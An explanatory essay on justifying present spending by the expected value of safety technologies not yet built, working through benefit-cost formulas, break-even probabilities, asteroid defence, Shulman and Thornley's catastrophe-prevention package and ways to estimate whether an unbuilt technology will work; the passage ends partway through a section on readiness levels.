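# Justifying action now by the expected value of safety technologies not yet built

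## The argument, its parts and a worked example

The expected value of a safety technology is the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance that it works and the chance that the harm would otherwise occur. People often appeal to this figure before the technology exists. They argue, for example, that a government should pay for a system to deflect asteroids or for research into making AI systems reliable, because even a modest chance of preventing such a large loss is worth far more than the money. Here, an *unbuilt technology* is a safety technology that someone has proposed or sketched but nobody has shown to work at the scale the argument requires.

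The American Economic Association, in *Does cost-benefit analysis apply to catastrophic events?* (2015), gave examples of spending on prevention: $40 million a year for research that could forestall a deadly pandemic, $500 million for a space telescope to spot threatening asteroids, and $2 billion to make power grids more resilient to an electromagnetic pulse. It likened such spending to an insurance policy for the planet. The comparison is limited, because a solvent insurer pays out after an insured loss, whereas a research programme can be funded for ten years and produce nothing. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, uses standard cost-benefit analysis to argue that governments, particularly the US government, should spend more on prevention.

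### The premises

Written out, the argument runs:

1. A certain harm is likely enough, given its size, to matter.
2. A technology that does not yet exist could reduce that harm.
3. The expected reduction is worth more than the technology costs.
4. So we should act now.

A harm can matter because it would be huge, even if it is unlikely. In *Public policy towards catastrophe*, Posner (2008) complained that policymakers pay too little attention to disasters that would cause enormous losses but whose probability is very low or unknown. Richard Posner is an American jurist who wrote a book on the subject and produced several of the standard calculations. The claim that a technology "could" reduce the harm is weak, because almost any plausible sketch satisfies it. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, where "could" has to be replaced with a number.

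The conclusion also goes further than the premises, which compare building the technology only with never building it. Starting in five years with better tools might bring the same benefit for less money. The word "act" is vague, since people use the argument to support three very different actions: paying for the technology, delaying a hazardous activity until the technology exists, and going ahead with the activity because they expect the technology to arrive. A numerical example makes it easier to see what each one requires.

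### The formula and an invented example

An expected value is the sum of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Insurance Journal (2017) worked through an example for asteroids, using the $2 million value that Posner's book put on a human life. At that value, a strike that killed 1.5 billion people would cost $3 quadrillion. With a yearly probability of one in 250,000, the expected loss is $12 billion a year, a figure the magazine called far from precise.

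Twelve billion dollars a year is what a perfect and certain defence would be worth. An unbuilt technology is neither perfect nor certain, so the formula needs two more factors:

*expected benefit = success probability × effectiveness × probability of the harm × size of the harm*

The success probability is the chance that the technology, once funded, works well enough and in time. Effectiveness is the share of the risk it removes if it works. The benefit-cost ratio is the expected benefit divided by the cost, and a project passes the test if this ratio is above 1.

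The following example is invented. A disaster has a 1% chance of happening in the next ten years and would cost $10 trillion, so the expected loss is $100 billion. A device that costs $2 billion to develop would halve the risk if it worked, and it has a 20% chance of working. That gives

0.20 × 0.50 × 0.01 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

and a benefit-cost ratio of 5.

The $10 billion is an expected value, not an amount that anyone will receive. The device has a four in five chance of failing, and even if it works, the disaster probably would not have happened without it. The chance that the device prevents a disaster that would otherwise have happened is one in a thousand, and multiplying that chance by $10 trillion gives $10 billion.

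A ratio of 5 is also not enough for a government to approve a project. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, tells officials not to accept or reject projects based on a ratio threshold, and to use ratios only to compare different ways of meeting the same objective. On this view, a project with a ratio below 1 can still be good value if it has large benefits that nobody can put a price on.

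### Lives, years and the next dollar

The example begins with a disaster valued at $10 trillion. When the loss consists mainly of deaths, official analysts calculate such a figure using the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental guidance* (2021) bases this value on what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $14.2 million and, on average, prevent one death. The department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* gives this same value for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, after adjusting for changes in prices and real incomes. At this rate, $10 trillion corresponds to about 700,000 deaths and no other damage. The value is a sum of many small payments for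 small reductions in risk, not the price at which a particular person would agree to die.

Timing enters the calculation through discounting, which means giving less weight to costs and benefits the later they occur. In a UK government example, £1,000 of benefit five years from now counts as £842 today at a rate of 3.5% a year. Governments choose these rates and sometimes change them. The University of York (2026) reported in November that the UK had cut its headline rate from 3.5% to 3%, the first significant change in a quarter of a century. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies in its 2003 guidance, Circular A-4, to use both 3% and 7%. The National Law Review reported that a 2023 revision dropped the 7% rate and set long-term rates that start at 2% and slowly fall. The office rescinded that revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according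 to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*.

For the invented device the choice of rate makes a modest difference. The example treats the $10 trillion as a value in today's money, already discounted. If it were instead the undiscounted loss from a disaster at the very end of the ten years, a 3% rate would bring the ratio down from 5 to about 3.7, and a 7% rate to about 2.5. The device still passes. Move the disaster a century away, though, and even at 3% the ratio is about 0.26. (The UK government discounts effects on life and health at only 1.5%, on the ground that an extra year of life does not lose value as people grow richer, so a disaster that consists mostly of deaths would fare better.)

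The ratio of 5 is also an average over the whole $2 billion. A funder deciding whether to add money needs the marginal value, which is what the next dollar achieves. Suppose the first $1 billion raises the success probability from zero to 18%, and the second billion adds only two more percentage points. The first billion then has a ratio of 9 and the second a ratio of 1, so the average of 5 would be the wrong number to cite in support of a third billion. The marginal value can also be higher than the average. Half a device may protect nobody, in which case the last of the money produces nearly all the benefit.

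### The break-even probability

Of all the inputs, the success probability is often the hardest to defend. One way round this is to leave it blank and work out what it would have to be. If the device were certain to work, it would be worth $50 billion. It costs $2 billion, which is 4% of that, so the break-even probability, at which expected benefit equals cost, is 4%. The same trick works for every other input. (The British term is a "switching value".)

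| Input | In the example | Break-even value, other inputs unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability | 20% | 4% |
| Effectiveness | 50% | 10% |
| Probability of the disaster in ten years | 1% | 0.2% |
| Size of the harm | $10 trillion | $2 trillion |
| Cost of the device | $2 billion | $10 billion |

In a talk reported by the American magazine Reason, Posner argued this way about bioterrorism. He valued the loss from an attack that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion. Federal research to prevent such an attack cost $2 billion a year, which implies an annual probability of one in 500,000, and Posner asserted that the true probability was much higher. This calculation holds only if the research would remove the whole risk. If the research had the same prospects as the invented device, a one-in-five chance of halving the risk, the break-even probability would be ten times higher,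 at one in 50,000. The claim that the true probability exceeds this higher figure may also be correct, but it is separate from Posner's.

Judging whether a probability exceeds the break-even level is often easier than estimating the probability itself. Farber (2014) writes in *Breaking Bad?* that an analyst who cannot say that a risk is 15% may still be able to say that it is at least 10% and less than 20%. If one engineer puts the device's probability of success at 10% and another at 40%, both put it above the 4% break-even level, so they don't have to agree on a number to decide whether to pay.

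Farber has reservations about the method, however. He notes that agencies use it when they are too uncertain to give a point estimate, and people that uncertain may be no better at setting upper and lower bounds. He also warns against deciding by whether a quantity is more likely than not to exceed the break-even point, since a small chance that it lies far above can matter more. He is writing about the size of a harm, but the warning also applies to probabilities of success. A funder might think it 80% likely that the device is a near-hopeless idea with a 1% chance of working, and 20% likely that it is a good idea with a 30% chance. This funder believes the device probably falls short of the 4% break-even point, but its overall chance of success is 6.8%, so the project passes with a ratio of 1.7.

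The break-even probability also becomes harder to judge as the stakes grow. If Posner's $1 quadrillion replaces the $10 trillion in the invented example, the break-even probability drops from 4% to 0.04%. Engineers may have a view on whether a device has a one-in-25 chance, but hardly anyone can tell a chance of one in 2,500 from one in 25,000. The method therefore helps least with the largest catastrophes, which its users most want to discuss.

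### What each present action requires

The argument for *paying to develop the technology* works only if the money changes what happens and no better use for it is at hand. The UK government has its officials compare every proposal with "business as usual", meaning what would happen without it. If a private company would have given the device a 15% chance of success anyway, the public $2 billion buys only the remaining five percentage points. The expected benefit is then $2.5 billion and the ratio 1.25. Low odds can still be acceptable to the payer, because if the device fails, the loss is $2 billion and the world faces the same danger as before.

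The argument for *delaying the hazardous activity until the technology exists* needs a premise about the cost of waiting. Suppose the disaster could come only from an activity that people can postpone, and that each year of delay costs $4 billion in lost benefits, net of the value of the risk avoided that year. The device's expected benefit exceeds its cost by $8 billion, so a two-year delay cancels the gain. The delay also has to last, which it won't if a competitor continues the activity, and someone has to be building the device in the meantime.

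*Going ahead because the technology is expected to arrive* needs by far the strongest premise, that the technology will probably work and be ready before the harm occurs. A benefit-cost ratio doesn't support that premise. The device has a ratio of 5 even though it has an 80% chance of failure. The programme lowers the expected loss from $100 billion to $90 billion, or $92 billion including the cost of the device. It therefore changes the decision only for activities worth between $92 billion and $100 billion. Activities worth more than that were worth the risk without the device, and activities worth less are not worth it even with the programme under way. Someone who moves from "this research is an excellent investment" to "so we can proceed" has substituted a different premise, which is easy to miss because the same calculation is cited for both claims. The prospect of the device may also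 lead people to relax the protections they already have, in which case the $92 billion estimate is too low.

### The basic case for and against

The case for such reasoning is that every protective technology was once unbuilt. A funder who demanded proof before paying would rule out all research, since research produces the proof. Refusing also requires a guess. Anyone who accepts the other figures in the example but rejects the device as too expensive is implicitly estimating its chance of success at below 4%, and could fairly be asked to justify that estimate.

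The case against this argument is that its decisive inputs are guesses. The UK government concedes that estimating probabilities is "often challenging and subjective", and suggests using historical data where possible, such as past numbers of people using a service, but a device that nobody has built has no such data. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007) critically examined Posner's claim that a simple cost-benefit framework could usefully assess asteroid impacts, particle-accelerator accidents, climate change and bioterrorism alike. The evidence for these risks differs, since asteroids have left craters to count, while there is no record of terrorists releasing plagues that killed 100 million people. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, it also multiplies their errors. The table above changes one input at a time, and each can be wrong by a factor of five before the device fails the test. But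 halving all four factors of the expected benefit gives a ratio of about 0.3, and doubling all four gives 80.

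## Valuing the catastrophe that would be averted

In the invented example, averting a $10 trillion disaster justified a device with as little as a 4% chance of working. Human extinction is a far larger loss, so the same formula justifies a technology with even a tiny chance of working. Matheny (2007) made this calculation for asteroids in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*.

### Matheny's asteroid defence

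Jason Matheny, an American economist, priced a system that would find the large asteroids near Earth and deflect any that were going to hit it. He assumed that:

- the system would cost $20 billion and provide a century of protection;
- without it, the chance of an extinction-size impact in that century is one in a million;
- the system would halve that chance;
- humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years, with a population of 10 billion.

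The last assumption puts 16 quadrillion years of human life at stake. Halving a one-in-a-million chance of losing them saves 8 billion life-years in expectation, at $2.50 each. Newberry (2021) reports in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* that government programmes commonly value a life-year at more than $100,000.

Nobody had deflected an asteroid by 2007, so the 50% was a guess, but the conclusion barely depends on it. The system would still cost less than $100,000 per life-year if it removed only one part in 80,000 of the risk, and it's hard to imagine an engineering study finding that a serious proposal would remove less. Posner's rule of thumb, as Resources describes it, sets spending on prevention equal to the expected loss and leaves the technology out of the calculation. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* reuses Matheny's 50% guess in its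 estimate for a different programme, one costing $250 million a year.

The figure of 1.6 million years does matter. If we count only the 10 billion people alive at the time of the impact, with 40 years left to each, the system saves 200,000 life-years in expectation. Each would cost $100,000, which makes the system a borderline case instead of a bargain.

The estimated chance that an asteroid will cause human extinction in the next century has also fallen since 2007, to about one in 150 million. Newberry reports that astronomers have now tracked over 95% of near-Earth asteroids at least 1 km wide and, very probably, all those of 10 km or more. At the new probability, Matheny's cost rises to $375 per life-year, still far below the $100,000 standard. If only people alive now count, it rises to $15 million.

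For people who care mainly about the living, smaller asteroids are a stronger reason to fund defence than extinction-size ones. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) quotes Matheny as saying that ordinary valuations of life would warrant $16 billion to $32 billion a year for asteroid defence even if humanity had only a generation left. Extinction-size impacts can't account for that much. But Newberry puts the pre-survey risk of an impact by an asteroid between 1 and 10 km wide at one in 5,000 per century, with 1.9 billion deaths expected if one hit. That is 3,800 expected deaths a year, which at $4 million to $8 million per death roughly matches Matheny's range. The surveys have since cut the risk to about one in 120,000, so the same calculation now gives around $1 billion a year. The surveys, which cost some $600 million, thus removed most of the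 expected harm that a deflection system was supposed to prevent.

Newberry calculates that the surveys cost about $31,600 per life saved, assuming a one-in-20 chance that advance warning of an impact would let people avert the deaths. He calls the one-in-20 figure a placeholder and the evidence for it relatively poor, since nobody has ever averted an impact. For the next stage of the search, which he prices at $1.2 billion, he gives $75,000 per life, but he leaves out the one-in-20 factor without saying so, as if finding the remaining asteroids removed the danger. With the factor restored, the cost is about $1.5 million per life. That is still well below the $14.2 million per life that US transport officials use, but the gap is much narrower.

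### What DART demonstrated

In September 2022 NASA tested one way of acting on an asteroid warning. Its Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) flew a spacecraft of about 570 kg into Dimorphos, an asteroid roughly 150 metres wide that orbits a larger one, Didymos. The aim was to change Dimorphos's nearly 12-hour orbital period by at least 73 seconds, according to Astronomy's *NASA has successfully moved an asteroid*. *Orbital period change of Dimorphos due to the DART kinetic impact* (2023) reports that the impact shortened the period by 33 minutes.

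The impact changed Dimorphos's orbit more than the spacecraft's momentum alone could explain. Dimorphos is a loose pile of rubble, and the debris thrown off by the impact gave it a further push, like exhaust from a rocket. Physics World reported that this recoil accounted for the difference between a seven-minute change in the orbital period and a 33-minute one. The strength of the recoil relative to the spacecraft's push is less certain, because nobody had measured the mass of Dimorphos. *Momentum Transfer from the DART Mission Kinetic Impact on Asteroid Dimorphos* puts the total momentum transferred at between 2.2 and 4.9 times what the spacecraft carried, depending on that mass.

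DART had to show that a spacecraft could target an asteroid at high speed and that the impact could change the asteroid's orbit, according to researchers quoted by Johns Hopkins APL (2023), the laboratory that ran the mission. It showed both, but it did not show how other asteroids would respond. That is one reason the European Space Agency sent a second spacecraft, Hera, to inspect the damage. Hera's team presented its first findings in November 2026. A Russian news report, *Зонд Hera приблизлся к астероиду Диморф и показал новые детальные снимки* (2026), describes a stadium-sized crater, an asteroid flattened on one side and tumbling chaotically, and hundreds of previously unknown boulders in orbit around the pair. The asteroid's mass had not yet been determined, according to Military Aerospace's *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026).

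DART is also weak evidence about whether we could deflect the asteroids in Matheny's calculation. An asteroid 10 km wide has about 300,000 times the mass of Dimorphos if the two are equally dense. DART slowed Dimorphos by 2.7 millimetres per second. The same push would change the larger asteroid's speed by about nine billionths of a metre per second, which would shift it by only metres over a decade, while Earth is nearly 13,000 km wide. Deflecting it would take a far larger impactor, many impactors or some other method, and none of these has been built.

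DART gave engineers good reason to raise their estimates of the chance of deflecting asteroids a few hundred metres across, but much less reason to do so for the largest ones. Matheny's conclusion does not depend on whether the spacecraft hit its target.

### Shulman and Thornley's package

An argument is open to suspicion if no test of the technology could change its conclusion. One remedy is to count only the people whom a government normally counts, which makes the estimated harm smaller. Boslough (2019) repeats a joke among asteroid defence scientists that 95% of NASA's budget for their field is "foreign aid", because Americans are 5% of the world's population. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley leave out the other 95% of people and ask whether a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters is worth its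 cost to Americans alone.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take its probability mostly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risks over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, their combined probability is 17% per century, or about 1.85% per decade.

| Step | Figure |
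|---|---|
| Cost of the package over ten years | under $400 billion |
| Reduction in the risk of a global catastrophe that decade | at least 0.1 percentage points |
| An American's chance of dying if a catastrophe happens | at least 5 in 9 |
| Expected American lives saved, out of 330 million people | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| The same, discounted for ten years at 7% a year | $646 billion |

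The benefit-cost ratio is about 1.6. The package would break even if it reduced the 1.85% risk by about 0.062 percentage points, or one thirtieth.

Several of these choices are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley use the lowest value of a statistical life in the Department of Transportation's range and the highest official discount rate. They count all the costs at the start and the benefit only at the end of the decade. They also round the total cost up from $319.6 billion. Their best guess is that the package would reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that figure, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the ratio is above 20.

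Valuing years of life instead of deaths prevented is also reasonable, but it lowers the estimated benefit. At $100,000 per year of life, a figure health economists often use, the 0.1-point reduction is worth about $412 billion, only just more than the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American researchers often cite but Shulman and Thornley consider out of date, the package as a whole costs more than it is worth.

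### What the money buys

Only part of the package is technology that hasn't been built yet. Much of the rest is diplomacy and administration, such as taking missiles off high alert, strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, and training laboratory staff. These measures can also fail, but they don't depend on new inventions.

The most expensive unbuilt item is the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a proposed network that would look for unfamiliar pathogens by tracking genetic material in waterways and wastewater. Covering the United States would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run, or $122.4 billion over the decade, 38% of the itemised total. The Biden administration's biodefence plans, at about $176 billion, include advanced protective equipment and prototype vaccines for the families of viruses most likely to cause a pandemic. Nuclear measures get up to $10 billion.

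AI safety and governance also get up to $10 billion. The safety part would pay for research on alignment (getting very powerful AI systems to do what people intend) and on how neural networks produce their behaviour. AI therefore accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's estimates and about 3% of the spending. That may be sensible if research is cheap and the field is small. Shulman and Thornley say the world was spending less than $100 million a year on the problem. But the 0.1 points is for the whole package, and they don't say how much AI research would contribute. In principle, the missile measures could produce the entire benefit. Someone who cites the $646 billion in support of alignment research, or of the observatory, therefore needs a separate estimate for that item.

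### One world in a thousand

Shulman and Thornley support the figure of 0.1 points with a thought experiment. They imagine an enormous set of worlds like ours that differ only in the things we are uncertain about, with each possibility appearing in proportion to the evidence for it. If a Democrat has a 55% chance of being the next president, on the evidence, then a Democrat wins in 55% of the worlds. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of these worlds. They call this "a low bar" and say they lack the room for a full defence.

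The thought experiment makes the probability easier to picture but adds no evidence about the package. It also makes the required effect look smaller than it is. They estimate that only 18 or 19 of the 1,000 worlds have a catastrophe this decade, and the package has to save one of those. Their preferred figure of 0.5 percentage points means saving five, more than a quarter, which is a bold claim about a wastewater network, a set of vaccines and some research grants.

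The claim also depends on Ord's estimates being roughly right. If the true risk is a tenth of what he thinks, fewer than two of the 1,000 worlds have a catastrophe, and the package would have to prevent over half of them to reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. His figure for AI is the largest and most speculative of the three, so people who think it is too high have a reason to doubt the benefit even if they think highly of the research.

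Rejecting the package also requires a guess, as rejecting the invented device did. Under the cautious assumptions, the guess is that the package has less than a 1 in 1,600 chance of preventing a catastrophe. There is no more evidence for that guess than for the optimistic one.

### Parts that fail inside a package that passes

The package can have a ratio of 1.6 even if some parts aren't worth funding. If the $20 billion for AI and nuclear risk produced two-thirds of the benefit, the remaining $300 billion, nearly all of it for biodefence, would produce about $215 billion of benefit, a ratio of 0.7. That split is plausible because AI and nuclear war make up 15 of the 18 percentage points in Ord's three estimates. A government that funded the whole package because of its average ratio would then waste money on the larger part.

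Shulman and Thornley reply that the most cost-effective measures have better benefit-cost ratios than the package as a whole. That is surely true, but it means other measures have worse ratios. The reply supports funding the best measures first but doesn't justify funding the worst. To defend the weaker measures, Shulman and Thornley need to drop their cautious assumptions. If the package reduces the risk by 0.5 percentage points, its benefit is $3.2 trillion, and even a third of that is more than three times the cost of the biodefence measures.

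Shulman and Thornley also argue for the pandemic measures without using imaginary worlds. Pandemics about as bad as COVID-19 happen roughly once a century, and one estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Reducing the yearly chance of such a pandemic from 1% to 0.8% is then worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures cost. They think a reduction of that size "seems easily achievable". That is again a judgement about things nobody has built, though the size and frequency of the harm come from experience, and Shulman and Thornley offer no equivalent argument for AI.

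Measures also reduce each other's value. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people this decade and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. The combined risk is 1%. Safer laboratory research that halves the chance of an outbreak would remove half a percentage point, and so would the observatory if it halved the chance that an outbreak ends in catastrophe. With both in place, the second removes only a quarter of a point, because the first has already halved the risk. Shulman and Thornley use this to argue that extra spending soon stops helping much. An unbuilt technology also loses value as other protections improve, as asteroid deflection did once astronomers had finished most of their survey.

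### Counting future generations

All these calculations change if we count the people who would live in later centuries. Some philosophers, known as longtermists, hold that it would be an overwhelming loss if those people never existed. Matheny estimated that the future holds 40,000 times as many life-years as the people alive at the time had left. With a multiplier that large, the 0.062 points needed to break even becomes too small to measure, and the differences between the parts of the package stop mattering.

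So does any limit on spending. At $100,000 per life-year, Matheny's 8 billion life-years are worth $800 trillion, so his asteroid system would pass the test at 40,000 times its price. RealClearScience reports a similar sum, in which all present and future lives, valued at just $50,000 each, justify spending up to $750 trillion a year to prevent an asteroid catastrophe. That is more than nine times the size of the world economy. *Defending the Only Home That We Have Ever Known*, an essay on planetary defence, goes further still. *Defending the Only Home That We Have Ever Known* suggests that one could call the value of the human race infinite, and concedes that cost-benefit methods begin to break down at that point. With an infinite loss, every measure that has any chance of working is worth any price, and the formula can no longer rank one above another. (Very small probabilities of very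 large benefits raise further problems, which come up later.)

Shulman and Thornley avoid appealing to the interests of future generations because many people reject the longtermist premise, and because a government that acted on it would demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care, or build sealed underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. Voters would not put up with this for long. The economist Charles Jones also gives future generations no weight in the main version of his model of AI safety spending.

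Shulman and Thornley also object to how Matheny used his result. The $100,000 standard comes from what living people will pay for their own health and safety, but he compared it with a cost per life-year that counts people who may never be born. Officials who funded everything that passed this test would spend far more than their citizens accept. Shulman and Thornley would count future generations only as far as citizens choose to pay for them. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on things like refuges, which would save few people now but might let humanity recover.

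Longtermists answer that governments already spend money on things their citizens would not buy for themselves, and that a politician may try to persuade voters that future people matter more than they had thought. The premise can also support modest budgets, if its holders accept limits on what a state may demand of the living. But it doesn't establish where those limits should be, which a treasury would need to know to set a budget figure.

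### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that even longtermists overstate the value of reducing risk. He disputes the assumption that humanity will have a vast future if it survives this century. If the risk of extinction is high now and stays high, another catastrophe will probably wipe out humanity soon anyway.

In a simple model, each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and the chance of extinction in every century is *r*. The expected value of the future is then *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. If *r* is 20%, the future is worth four centuries, and removing all of this century's risk while leaving later risks unchanged raises that to five. If *r* is 1%, the same change raises the value from 99 centuries to 100, which is also a gain of one. In general, removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk gains *fv*, whatever the size of *r*.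 The benefit therefore can never exceed the value of a single century, which is large but not astronomical.

In this model, Matheny's figure of 1.6 million years, or 16,000 centuries, requires a total extinction risk of about one in 16,000 per century. Someone who thinks the risk is and will remain 20% per century can't use that figure. At that risk, surviving the present century is worth five centuries, and his asteroid system costs about $8,000 per life-year instead of $2.50. That is still below the $100,000 threshold, but the margin for error shrinks from a factor of 40,000 to about 12. The guess that the system would remove 50% of the asteroid risk then begins to matter, because the system would fail if it removed 4% or less.

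The usual reply is that the danger is temporary. Ord thinks humanity is in an unusually risky period and could reach lasting safety after it. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, then removing this century's risk gains 200 centuries rather than one. Thorstad accepts that this would restore most of the value, but asks for evidence that the risk will fall so far and stay low for so long. Some of the reasons people give for expecting this, such as settling other planets or handing protection over to advanced AI, are forecasts about technology that nobody has built.

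Shulman and Thornley's calculation doesn't depend on the reply, because it leaves out the distant future. They estimate that about 80% of the American life-years the package would save belong to people already alive, and that the benefit to those people alone is worth $517 billion.

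## Estimating whether the technology will work

Matheny's asteroid system passes the test at almost any success rate, but most proposals have a smaller margin. The invented device's ratio is 25 times its success probability if the other inputs stay fixed, so a 5% chance of working would cut the ratio from 5 to 1.25. The device would still pass, but a 25% cost overrun would then lower the ratio to 1.

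People estimate the chance that an unbuilt device will work by asking experts, checking how often similar projects have succeeded, or splitting the project into stages and multiplying the chances of passing each one. They often combine these methods.

### Asking experts

Expert judgement is often the only way to estimate whether a new technology will work. Experts draw on their knowledge of the engineering and of earlier attempts, but their answers also depend on what they assume the question means. "Will the device work?" could mean that a prototype works in a laboratory, or that enough devices are in place before the disaster. An engineer thinking of the prototype might say 60% and one thinking of the finished system 10%, without disagreeing. A usable question specifies the budget, the deadline and the performance that counts as success. Effectiveness needs a separate question, because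 otherwise an expert may lower the probability on the grounds that the device would only half work, and applying the formula would then count the same shortfall twice.

It's also hard to know whom to ask for an estimate. The people who know most about an unbuilt technology are usually the ones working on it, and they chose the work because they found it promising. A funder also mostly hears from the teams whose estimates were high. Leaving out everyone who works on the technology would remove this upward bias, but it would also remove much of the knowledge needed for a good estimate.

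Suppose eight engineers assess the device, and seven give it a 2% chance of working while the eighth gives it 26%. The average is 5%, so the device passes with a ratio of 1.25. Without the eighth engineer, the average is 2% and the ratio is 0.5, so it fails. The decision depends on one person, whose estimate may be higher because they understand the device better than the others or because they hope to build it.

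An engineer's estimate that a new device has a 20% chance of working is hard to check, because it yields a single result, perhaps 15 years later, and both success and failure are compatible with 20%. A weather forecaster's estimates are easier to check because there are many past forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on a hundred different days, it should rain on about 20 of them.

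### The record of similar projects

A reference class is a set of past projects similar enough for their record to inform a forecast. Medicine has unusually good records because drug candidates normally go through the same sequence of human trials. Phase 1 tests safety, Phase 2 tests whether the drug works against a particular disease, and Phase 3 tests it in larger populations and against alternatives. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) traced 41,040 industry programmes, each one drug for one disease, between 2000 and 2015. Of the programmes that entered Phase 1, 13.8% ended in approval. The figure was 3.4% for cancer drugs and 33.4% for vaccines against infectious diseases.

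*Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* cites an industry analysis of 7,455 programmes between 2006 and 2015 that put the overall chance of approval at 9.6%. For cell and gene therapies, which are newer, *Forecasting the potential impact of cell and gene therapies in France* uses an estimate of 10.8% from a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Factors Affecting Combination Trial Success (FACTS)* estimates that 12.4% of treatments that combine drugs will win approval.

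The invented device isn't a drug, but putting these rates into its formula shows how much the choice of class can matter.

| Reference class, counted from Phase 1 | Share approved | Ratio for the invented device |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer drugs | 3.4% | 0.85 |
| All programmes, 2006–2015 | 9.6% | 2.4 |
| Cell and gene therapies | 10.8% | 2.7 |
| Drug combinations | 12.4% | 3.1 |
| All programmes, 2000–2015 | 13.8% | 3.5 |
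| Vaccines for infectious diseases | 33.4% | 8.4 |

The vaccine rate is the obvious place to start for the prototype vaccines in Shulman and Thornley's package, but it averages over easy and difficult targets. A vaccine against a virus family that has never had one is presumably among the difficult ones. A narrower class would fit better but contain fewer cases. The study of drug combinations, for example, covered only 113, and two of those had won approval when the researchers collected their data. The 95% confidence interval around its 12.4% estimate runs from 0 to 25.5%, so the device's ratio could be anything from 0 to 6.4.

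A success rate also depends on the stage at which counting starts. Wong and colleagues note that people often quote a success rate of 1% to 3% for drug development, and that their own figure is much higher because it counts only drugs that reached human trials. A technology that exists only as a sketch hasn't reached the equivalent of Phase 1, so a Phase 1 success rate overestimates its chances.

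Estimates of success also depend on how failure is defined. *Clinical Trial Risk in Hepatitis C* separates medical failures, where a drug was unsafe or missed its main goal, from commercial ones, where development stopped for at least two years. A government that wants a drug as protection against a pandemic might keep paying for one that a company would drop, so the commercial record could understate the drug's chances. These statistics can also overstate the chances, because they count a vaccine as a success even if it is approved two years after the pandemic has ended, which the formula treats as a failure.

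Many unbuilt technologies have no obvious reference class. DART, for example, is a single test of asteroid deflection. Research on making AI systems reliable could be grouped with software engineering, drug development or unsolved problems in mathematics. Choosing the class therefore still requires expert judgement, just at an earlier step than estimating the odds directly.

### Multiplying the stages

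A project with no close precedents may still consist of familiar steps. If the invented device has an 80% chance of working in the laboratory, a 50% chance of then working as a full-size prototype, and a 50% chance after that of being ready in time, its overall chance is

0.80 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 20%

This is the correct way to combine the figures as long as each one assumes that the earlier stages have succeeded. Leaving out a stage can make the estimate too high. If local opposition has an even chance of blocking the finished device, the success probability falls to 10% and the ratio to 2.5. A sceptic can make the estimate too low by splitting the project into many small steps. Ten steps with an 80% chance each give an overall chance of 11%, and few people would think to give a near-certain step, such as hiring a competent welder, a probability of 99.9%.

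People also tend to forget that the probability of passing each stage should assume the earlier stages have succeeded. Suppose the device is equally likely to be a good idea, with a 90% chance of passing each of three stages, or a bad one, with a 30% chance at each. Before the work begins, the chance of passing any given stage is 60%. Multiplying three of those gives 22%, but the true chance of passing all three is 38%. A device that has passed the first stage is probably a good idea, so its chance of passing the second is 75%, and if it passes that, its chance at the third is 84%. Drug developers see the same effect. *A modelling framework for improved design and decision-making in drug development* explains that companies choose which candidates to continue after each trial, so the drugs that enter a late trial differ from the ones that started.

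Even when success rates have been measured, multiplying them can give a different answer from counting successes directly. Wong and colleagues report that 66.4% of drug programmes pass Phase 1, 58.3% pass Phase 2 and 59.0% pass Phase 3. Multiplied together, these rates give 23%, well above the 13.8% they counted directly. Part of the gap looks like a misprint. The 58.3% is identical to their figure for infectious diseases alone, and adding up their nine disease groups gives 48.6%, which lowers the product to 19%. The rest of the gap comes from programmes that were still running when the data ended. The direct count excludes those still in Phase 2 or 3, which had all passed at least one phase, but includes those that failed early, so it is probably too low as a forecast for a new drug.

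Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that, in models where an AI catastrophe requires several steps, the spread around each estimate matters at least as much as the central value. The same applies to a technology that has to pass several stages. Suppose each of three stages is equally likely to be easy, with a 90% chance of success, or hard, with a 10% chance, independently of the others. On average the device has a 12.5% chance of working, about 3.1 times its 4% break-even point. But most of that average comes from the one-in-eight case in which all three stages are easy and the chance is 73%. In half of the cases at least two stages are hard and the chance is below 1%, far short of break-even.

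### Readiness levels

Engineers often rate a project's progress by its technology readiness level, on a nine-point scale that originated at NASA. At level 1, someone has observed the basic principles. At level 3 there is an experimental proof of concept, at level 6 a prototype has worked in realistic conditions, and at level 9 the finished system has worked in actual use.

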